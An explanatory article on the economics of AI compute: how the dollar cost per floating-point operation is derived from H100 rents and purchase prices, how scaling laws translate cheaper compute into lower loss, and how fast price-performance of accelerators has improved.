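# The price of AI compute: dollars per floating-point operation, scaling laws and accelerator supply

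## What does one floating-point operation cost, and how is that worked out?

AI compute is the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A single FLOP costs too little to quote, so prices are easier to give per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a billion billion. In early 2026, 10¹⁸ FLOP cost between one and two dollars on a widely rented chip. Training a leading language model takes 10²⁵ FLOP or more, so a one-dollar difference in that price changes the total cost by at least $10 million.

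### Chips, speeds and formats

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator is a chip that does this quickly. Most of the world's spending on accelerators from 2023 to 2025 went to Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Nvidia's H100, on the market since 2022, is convenient for calculating the cost of an operation because its sale price is known and it has a busy rental market.

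A chip's speed is the number of floating-point operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. In papers, "FLOPs" can mean either.

The speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, because each operation needs less circuitry and there is less data to move, but it also makes the arithmetic less precise. Before 2019 most developers trained in 32 bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in a 16-bit format, BF16, and some developers now do part of the training in 8 bits.

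Peak speed is what a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units worked without a pause. For the H100 it is 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's datasheet lists twice that, 1,979 trillion, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Ordinary "dense" training does not use that mode, so a cost estimate based on the larger number will be half the true cost. A slower version of the H100, on a standard expansion card, reaches about 756 trillion.

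Real training falls well short of peak speed, and the share of the peak that a workload achieves is called its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs across many chips. Meta's figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) fall within that range: 43% for its 405-billion-parameter model on 8,192 H100s, 41% on 16,384, and 38% once the passages of text grew much longer. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a program for modelling such clusters, attributes only about 7% of lost speed to network traffic and to gaps in the hand-over of work between chips. The program uses a single assumed factor of 42% for everything else: arithmetic routines that do not fill the chip, slow machines that hold up the others, uneven division of the work, pauses to save progress, and chips that slow down to avoid overheating. Epoch AI found that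 utilisation rose by a factor of only about 1.1 a year among 22 models with usable estimates. Forty per cent is therefore a fair round figure for a large job.

The last unit is the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator of any make used for one hour. Owners who rent out compute price it per GPU-hour.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them with its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contains the plainest derivation of how many operations this takes. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error.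 It computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the model's intermediate results, and each set costs about as much as the forward pass. That makes 4 FLOP more, and so:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Chip makers also count a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, so this total and the speeds on a datasheet are in the same unit.

The estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token can be tested against Llama 3. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta's experiments suggested a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 4.0 × 10²⁵, about 5% above the budget.

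The rule leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the passage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which introduced the factor of 6, gives the number of operations per token in the forward pass as 2N + 2 × layers × passage length × width, where N is the number of parameters and the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With passages of 8,192 tokens, the second term adds 4% to the first. With passages of 131,072 tokens, which Meta used for one stage of the training, it adds 67%, so the simple rule is no longer accurate enough.

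The count is different for some other kinds of training. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only the parameters that token uses are counted. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from how well they score. For one common method, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter for every token the model generates: 2 for the forward pass that generates it, 2 for a forward pass in which a reference copy of the model evaluates it, and the usual 6 for learning from it.

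Chips also do work that the rule leaves out. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. *MLSYSIM* cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips in which the hardware ran at 57.8% of its peak, but only 46.2% of the peak went into operations the model required. The lower figure, called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), belongs with the factor of 6. Using the higher one would understate the cost by a fifth.

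If a developer keeps a model's parameter count or data secret, outsiders can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. For example, OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. The V100, an older Nvidia chip, has a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, so at an assumed utilisation of 30% the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

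### From an hour's rent to the price of an operation

Dividing the price of an hour by the operations that a chip completes in that hour gives the price of one:

**Cost per FLOP = price per GPU-hour ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)**

An H100 rented for $2.35 an hour under a one-year contract in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4, or 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations, in an hour. The price of 10¹⁸ FLOP is therefore $2.35 ÷ 1.42, or $1.65.

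At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, such as training a one-trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens, costs $165 million. It needs 70 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. Twice as many chips would halve the time at the same cost, provided that utilisation held up. Meta's compute budget for Llama 3 405B would cost about $63 million at the same rental price. These figures cover a single run that goes to plan and exclude earlier experiments, staff and data.

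Utilisation changes the price considerably. At 30% utilisation, the price rises to $2.20 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at 50% it falls to $1.32. For the run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the difference is $88 million at the same hardware prices.

The number format also affects the price, though less than a datasheet suggests. The H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, which on paper halves the price to about $0.83. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on consumer graphics cards at Tsinghua University and found that 8-bit training increased speed by a factor of 1.36 for a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Only 72% of the operations ran in 8 bits, which caps the speedup at 1.56, and converting numbers between formats reduced it further. The lower precision also made the model slightly worse, equivalent to losing 2% of the compute. The same speedup on an H100 would lower the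 price from $1.65 to about $1.21, but a different chip and a far larger model could easily behave differently.

### The same sum for a chip one owns

For a developer that buys its chips, the calculation starts from the purchase price instead of rent. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 sold for $26,000 in 2025, including its module but not the server. Dividing that price by the 35,040 hours in four years of constant use gives $0.74 an hour. At 40% utilisation, this comes to $0.52 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $52 million for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, a little under a third of the rental figure.

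Other hardware accounts for part of the gap. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a complete server cost about 1.64 times as much as the accelerators inside it, and that the network between servers multiplied the total by a further 1.23. Together they double the outlay to about $52,000 per chip and the hourly charge to $1.50. The factor of 1.64 is an average over three older generations of Nvidia chip. The paper also cites a cost breakdown for an H100 server that implies a factor of about 1.4, which would make the hourly charge $1.28.

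Electricity adds little to the cost. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the average draw is 75% of the maximum and cooling and power distribution add a tenth, as Cottier and colleagues assume for the largest data-centre owners, each chip needs roughly one kilowatt, which costs about 8 cents an hour at an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

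The owner also has to pay for the building, its upkeep and interest on the money, and has to cover the hours when the chips are idle. The figure of $0.74 per hour optimistically assumes constant use. If the chip works 80% of the time, its $26,000 comes to $0.93 per working hour. The owner's profit is whatever remains of the rent after all these costs.

Estimates of the full cost of ownership vary. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts it at $1.17 per H100-hour for a hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that runs data centres on the largest scale), based on July 2026 price surveys and the firm's own cost model. That is less than the $1.50 for chip, server and network alone, so the two calculations must assume different hardware prices or working lives. A working life of five years would reduce the $1.50 to $1.20. The $2.35 rent is twice SemiAnalysis'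 figure. Cottier and colleagues found a similar ratio in other data on leading models up to 2023, where costs based on cloud rents were about twice as high, on average, as costs based on owned hardware.

The cost of an operation also depends on how the owner spreads the chip's purchase price over the years. The share assigned to one training run is the run's amortised cost. The simplest method charges the same amount for every hour, but Cottier and colleagues assume a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones appear. On that schedule the $26,000 chip costs $0.82 an hour in its first year and $0.31 in its fourth, so the same run has a much higher amortised cost on new chips than on old ones.

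### Production cost, sale price and rent

An accelerator therefore has three prices. Production cost is what its designer pays for materials, manufacturing and assembly. The sale price is what a buyer pays for the finished chip. Rent is what a user pays the chip's owner for an hour of its time. For the H100 they lie far apart, even after conversion to the same unit (four years of constant use, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation):

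| | Price | Per GPU-hour | Per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | about $5,300 per chip | $0.15 | $0.11 | $11 million |
| Sale price | $26,000 per chip | $0.74 | $0.52 | $52 million |
| Rent | $2.35 per hour | $2.35 | $1.65 | $165 million |

The production cost is the least reliable number in the table. Nvidia does not publish a cost breakdown, so Cottier and colleagues estimated the figure from outside analysts' breakdowns of the chip and its server.

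Comparisons between chips often mix these prices. Epoch AI uses the sale price for Nvidia's chips, but Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design, so for the TPU and Trainium it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI notes that an outside buyer would probably pay more. Luo and colleagues calculated that a consumer RTX 5090 card delivers 2.7 times as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. They priced the H200 at a market rent of $4.00 an hour, but the RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour, based on their own spending on hardware and electricity, spread over five years. They add that some private providers charge similar rents for the consumer card, which would make the comparison fairer than it looks.

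A fourth measure, price-performance, divides a chip's peak speed by its sale price. An H100 at $26,000 gives 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Most studies of long-run trends use some version of this measure because both numbers are fairly easy to find, but it leaves out utilisation, electricity and the chip's lifespan.

The three prices can also move separately. Epoch AI puts the H100's sale price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. In 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that the price of memory, which every accelerator needs, had risen sixfold in a year and that one-year H100 rents were up 40% from their October 2025 low. Meanwhile, Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had barely changed their prices. The increase in rents raised the price of 10¹⁸ FLOP on the same chip from $1.19 to $1.65 in five months.

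Which price to use depends on the decision. A company that has no chips and wants to train one model this year would pay the rental price. A company planning a data centre would pay the sale price, plus the cost of everything that surrounds the chip. Once it owns the hardware, using a chip for an hour costs little more than the electricity if the chip would otherwise be idle, but $2.35 in lost rent if the company could have rented it out at that rate.

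## How do scaling laws turn cheaper compute into better models?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and its training compute. The price of an operation determines how many operations a budget buys, and the scaling law gives the effect of those operations on the error. Halving the price lets the same budget buy twice as many operations, but under the best-known law this removes only about a tenth of the error that more training could remove.

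### Error as a power of compute

The error in these formulas is called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and a lower loss means a higher probability.

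*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and others, reported in 2020 that the loss follows power laws. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When compute was the only limit, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is training compute. Each doubling of compute therefore multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.050), a reduction of 3.4%.

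They also worked out how to split a growing compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 5.4 times as large but trained on less than twice as much text. Over the next two years, developers built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

The Kaplan formula predicts that loss keeps falling towards zero as compute grows, although no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and his colleagues acknowledged this and estimated that their equations would contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Meta's compute budget for Llama 3 405B was more than 40 times that estimate.

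### Dividing a budget between size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. More compute can shrink A/N^α and B/D^β, whose sum is the reducible loss, but not E.

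Since training compute is about 6ND, a fixed budget forces a choice: twice the parameters means half the tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point a 1% increase in size would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in data. Solving for N and D gives:

**N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))**

Hoffmann and colleagues reported exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data from this formula. They also used two methods that found the best model for each level of compute more directly. One gave 0.50 for both exponents, and the other gave 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data. Size and data should therefore grow at roughly the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

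Much of the disagreement with Kaplan comes from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and his co-authors used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made shorter runs look worse than they would have been with a schedule that matched their length, which distorted the advice on how much data to use. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size follows a slightly different trend at larger scales.

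To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test.

### A correction to the constants

The published constants do not fit the Chinchilla data well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the same formula. The size exponent α barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.35, but the data exponent β rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82.

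The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate. For a model like Chinchilla, the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The refit is the better guide, although each exponent still has a standard error of about 0.02.

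### The law in dollars

When a developer divides compute in the best way, the size term and the data term both shrink as the same power of compute:

**Reducible loss = K × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)**

K is a constant that depends on A, B, α and β. Compute is the budget divided by the cost per FLOP, so the law in dollars is:

**L = E + K × (cost per FLOP ÷ budget)^γ**

Only the ratio of price to budget appears in the formula. Halving the price therefore has exactly the same effect as doubling the budget.

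With Hoffmann's published exponents, γ is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or 0.154. Halving the price multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.154), which is 0.90. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute. The refit makes γ 0.178, which is somewhat more favourable:

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Compute exponent γ | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by halving the price | 10% | 12% |
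| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 90 times | 49 times |
| Best model for 10²⁶ FLOP | 330 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens |
| Reducible loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.109 nats | 0.063 nats |
| Loss removed by halving the price at that scale | 0.011 nats | 0.007 nats |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $165 million at the H100 rental price of March 2026. Halving its reducible loss would raise the cost to about $15 billion according to the published constants, or $8 billion according to the refit. The refit has a steeper exponent, but it leaves less to gain at this scale because more of the loss is irreducible. Under the refit, halving the price of compute lowers the total loss of 1.88 nats by only 0.4%.

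After the 40% increase in H100 rental prices up to March 2026, a fixed budget bought 28% fewer operations. By the same formula, the reducible loss of the best model that budget could train rose by 5 or 6%.

Cheaper compute helps a developer much more if it only wants to match an existing model. Reaching a given loss takes a fixed number of operations, so halving the price per operation halves the cost. The formula assumes that training methods stay the same, but better methods also reduce the number of operations needed.

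Estimates of the exponents depend on the fitting method. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted a small neural network to the Chinchilla data instead of the usual formula and obtained a γ of 0.16, which would mean that halving the reducible loss takes about 76 times as much compute. The best division of the budget also varies with the training text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists results from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the exponent for model size ranges from 0.45 to 0.58 across three datasets.

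Extrapolation adds uncertainty, since the largest models used to fit the Chinchilla formula had 16 billion parameters and the table above extends it to a trillion. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of size and data interact. In one test of predictions far outside the fitted range, its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but in another the two errors were almost equal. The percentages in the table are therefore safer to use than the losses in nats.

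### Loss is not capability

A reduction of 0.007 nats may matter, because small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 nats below Gopher's, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. The difference in loss is about a seventh of Gopher's reducible loss. A developer whose model already had a good balance of size and data would need about 2.3 times the compute to cut its reducible loss by the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser and the mix of training text, so the balance of size and data may not account for the whole improvement.

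In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that loss was closely related to average accuracy on a broad set of benchmarks. The lower the loss already was, the more accuracy a further small reduction brought. Results for single categories of task were less regular. Kaplan and his co-authors had warned that a smooth decline in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

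Dollars per FLOP is still the right price to watch, because a developer pays for the same operations whether it measures loss or accuracy. But halving that price doesn't raise benchmark scores by a fixed number of points, and the gain on one benchmark does little to predict the gain on another.

### Text can run out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. According to the refit, the best run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta planned for Llama 3, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 155 trillion. A developer with only 16 trillion can use more compute to train a larger model, but the data term does not shrink.

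A limit of 16 trillion training tokens would barely reduce the benefit of the first price cut. Halving the price at 10²⁶ FLOP would still lower the loss by about 0.007 nats, because a moderately oversized model is nearly as good as a balanced one. The limit would matter more for larger cuts. If the price fell by a factor of 1,000, the reducible loss would drop from 0.063 to 0.018 nats with unlimited text, but only to 0.033 nats with 16 trillion tokens.

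Developers can also train on the same text several times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an extension of the Chinchilla law in which the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially, so repetition can raise the effective amount of data only up to a ceiling. Actual results can be worse than this law predicts. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when models with 300 million parameters were trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens, their loss on new text began to rise after a certain number of passes. The models had started to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that did not help with anything else.

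When developers have no more text to buy, they may still recover some of the lost improvement by using extra compute for ensembling, which means training several models on the same data and combining their predictions. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) studies this approach.

If more text is available but costs money, its price is part of the budget. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, derives an allocation that matches Chinchilla's when data is free and shifts towards less text, repeated more times, as data becomes expensive. For a developer who has to buy text, dollars per FLOP covers only part of the cost of a better model, and the price of new, useful tokens may matter more.

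### Smaller models, trained for longer

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but it does not account for inference, which is running the finished model for users. Inference needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

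Sardana and colleagues modified the calculation to account for this. They fixed the loss that the developer wants and looked for the model that reaches it with the least total compute:

**Total compute ≈ 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × inference tokens**

For example, a developer might want the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expect the model to process 2 trillion tokens for users over its lifetime. The developer could get the same quality from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text. Training would take more compute, but inference would take so much less that total compute would fall by 17%.

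The case for a smaller model is stronger in dollars than in operations, because an operation usually costs more during inference than during training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, which leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time. Sardana and colleagues assumed a utilisation of 50% for training and for reading prompts but 1% for writing answers. They calculated that, with 2 trillion inference tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needs only 1.3% more operations than the model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

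At the March 2026 rent, 10¹⁸ FLOP on an H100 costs $1.65 at 40% utilisation and $66 at 1%. One per cent is pessimistic, and serving many users at once raises utilisation considerably. Even so, a price per FLOP based on training utilisation can badly understate the cost of inference. Dollars per token served is a better measure of that cost, and it depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic speed.

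Training a small model for longer has diminishing returns too. Sardana and colleagues trained their smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would suggest. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula to all 47 models, α was 0.18 and β was 0.24, which would make γ about 0.10. With that exponent, halving the price of compute removes only 7% of the reducible loss. Their models and training text differed from Hoffmann's, so the extreme ratios may not explain the whole difference in exponents.

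### Reinforcement learning follows another curve

All the laws so far describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers to problems in mathematics, programming and other fields. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, 3.75% of its pre-training compute. The paper also cites increases of roughly ten times or more in reinforcement-learning compute between successive models from OpenAI and xAI.

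The natural measure at this stage is the pass rate, the share of problems that the model solves. It cannot exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.) After more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

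On this curve, the value of cheaper compute depends on how much compute the developer already uses. The steepness, B, was about 2 for their best method. At that steepness, doubling compute from half of C_mid to C_mid raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 20% to 50%, and the next doubling raises it to 80%. Going from four to eight times C_mid adds only about 4 percentage points.

Beyond that, a developer has to raise the ceiling. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic, and the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Cheaper compute could not have achieved that with the old settings, although the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had improved the rest of the method. Model size also mattered, since a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's result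 with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Cheaper pre-training can therefore improve the results of reinforcement learning too.

Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, which are a more useful unit than FLOPs for reinforcement learning. Much of the time goes into generating answers, with the low utilisation typical of inference, and chips can also sit idle while they wait for one another. One of the largest efficiency gains came from reducing that idle time. The price of an hour and the amount of learning it produces therefore matter more to a developer than the price of a nominal FLOP.

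A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), argues that most runs with limited compute end long before the plateau, and that a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the score, then fits about as well. In its tests, both laws gave reliable forecasts in mathematics up to twice the compute used for fitting, which is the increase a fixed budget could buy if the price halved. Forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable.

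## How fast has compute become cheaper, and why do estimates differ?

Estimates of how long it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much computing speed range from 1.7 to about five years. At the 2025 sale price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about $52 million worth of H100 time. Five years later, the same run would cost $7 million if price-performance doubled every 1.7 years, but $26 million if it doubled every 5.1 years. The estimates differ mainly because the studies measured different things, most importantly different number formats.

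### Early studies of graphics cards

The first studies used ordinary graphics cards, whose prices are public. Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020) tracked the lowest price per unit of 32-bit computing speed. At launch prices, this fell by about 17% a year from late 2007 to early 2020, a rate that would cut it tenfold in 12.5 years and double speed per dollar every 3.8 years. Bergal also collected 38,138 prices for 352 cards, apparently from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and removed the cheapest 5% to exclude brief bargains. At these street prices, a tenfold fall would take about 17 years, and speed per dollar would double every 5.1 years. She preferred this slower estimate because street prices are closer to what people paid. Cryptocurrency miners pushed up card prices in 2017, but leaving out the years after 2016 hardly changed the result.

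Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI (2022) found much faster progress. They combined two datasets to get 470 graphics cards that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted a trend to all of them instead of only the cheapest. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For 26 models that researchers had used in machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval of 1.54 to 3.13 was too wide to show a real difference from the full set. The shorter time may only reflect laboratories moving to better cards as their budgets grew, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took 2.5 years as the more reliable figure.

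They also listed Bergal's 32-bit result as a doubling every 4.4 years, which matches neither of her calculations. The figure seems to come from treating a 17% yearly fall in price as a 17% yearly rise in speed per dollar. When a price falls by 17%, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.83, or 1.20, times as much, so the rise is 20%. Correcting this narrows but does not close the gap between the two studies.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years across 33 accelerators, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. For each chip with a known launch price, the paper adjusted the price for inflation and spread it over two years. Google's TPUs had no launch price, so the paper estimated their cost from July 2023 Google Cloud rental prices, assuming a 40% profit margin.

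Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* plots individual chips but gives no growth rate. It divides each chip's peak 32-bit speed by its purchase price in 2024 dollars. Because no price index exists for AI goods, the chart adjusts for inflation with US consumer prices, which reflect what else the money could have bought. The underlying data, Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025), cover 51 chips, from an Nvidia gaming card of June 2008 to AMD's MI300X of December 2023, and include none of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The specifications and prices come from Epoch AI's hardware database, so the chart is not independent evidence.

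| Study | Chips | Speed | Price | Inflation adjustment | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, launch prices | Cheapest cards, 2007–2020 | 32-bit | Launch | 2019 dollars | 3.8 years |
| AI Impacts, street prices | Cheapest cards, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | Online listings | 2019 dollars | 5.1 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 cards, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | One price per model | None stated | 2.46 years |
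| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 accelerators | 32-bit | Launch price or adjusted rent | Yes | 2.1 years |
| Our World in Data | 51 chips, 2008–2023 | 32-bit | Purchase | 2024 dollars | No trend given |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for number format | Estimated purchase price | 2025 dollars | 1.7 years |

### What the average dollar bought

The older studies counted each chip model once, regardless of how many units buyers bought. Epoch AI has since built a series that measures how much compute buyers got for the average dollar they spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 through 2025. It covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

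The measure of speed is Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

**TPP = peak operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15.8 quadrillion. Its TPP is the same at 8 bits, because it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. At $26,000, the H100 provides about 609 billion units of TPP per dollar.

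For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the TPP of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

**Performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

The same result comes from averaging the performance per dollar of the different chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Epoch AI publishes both numbers, so anyone can rebuild a quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, with the H100 at its 2025 price as 1, the calculation is:

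| Chip | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| All others | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | | 139.8 |

The average dollar spent in that quarter bought 2.32 times (139.8 / 60.12) as much TPP as a dollar spent on an H100, or about 1.4 trillion units.

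The Trainium2 and the TPU look exceptionally cheap, largely because the series prices them at what Amazon and Google pay their suppliers. They account for only 5% of the spending, so they have a limited effect on the average, which would be 2.18 without them.

The same calculation for all twelve quarters gives:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
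| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to this series and obtained 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. This corresponds to a doubling time of 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Without the adjustment for inflation, the rate is 45%.

Growth in compute per dollar was not constant. Until the middle of 2024 it was only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and H200, and their price fell slowly. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, then took 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later, and average compute per dollar roughly doubled in a year. The estimated prices of the Blackwell chips did not change in that time, so the gain came from buyers switching to the newer generation.

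The mix of chips also lowered the average in 2024 because it included the H20, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without it, the average for the third quarter of 2024 would have been 1.12 instead of 1.03, so a little of the later rise came from the H20 dropping out of the mix.

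The switch to Blackwell had a large effect on the supply of computing power. From 2024 to 2025, total spending on the chips in the series rose by 63% while performance per dollar rose by 91%, so the gain in performance per dollar added more computing power than the extra spending did.

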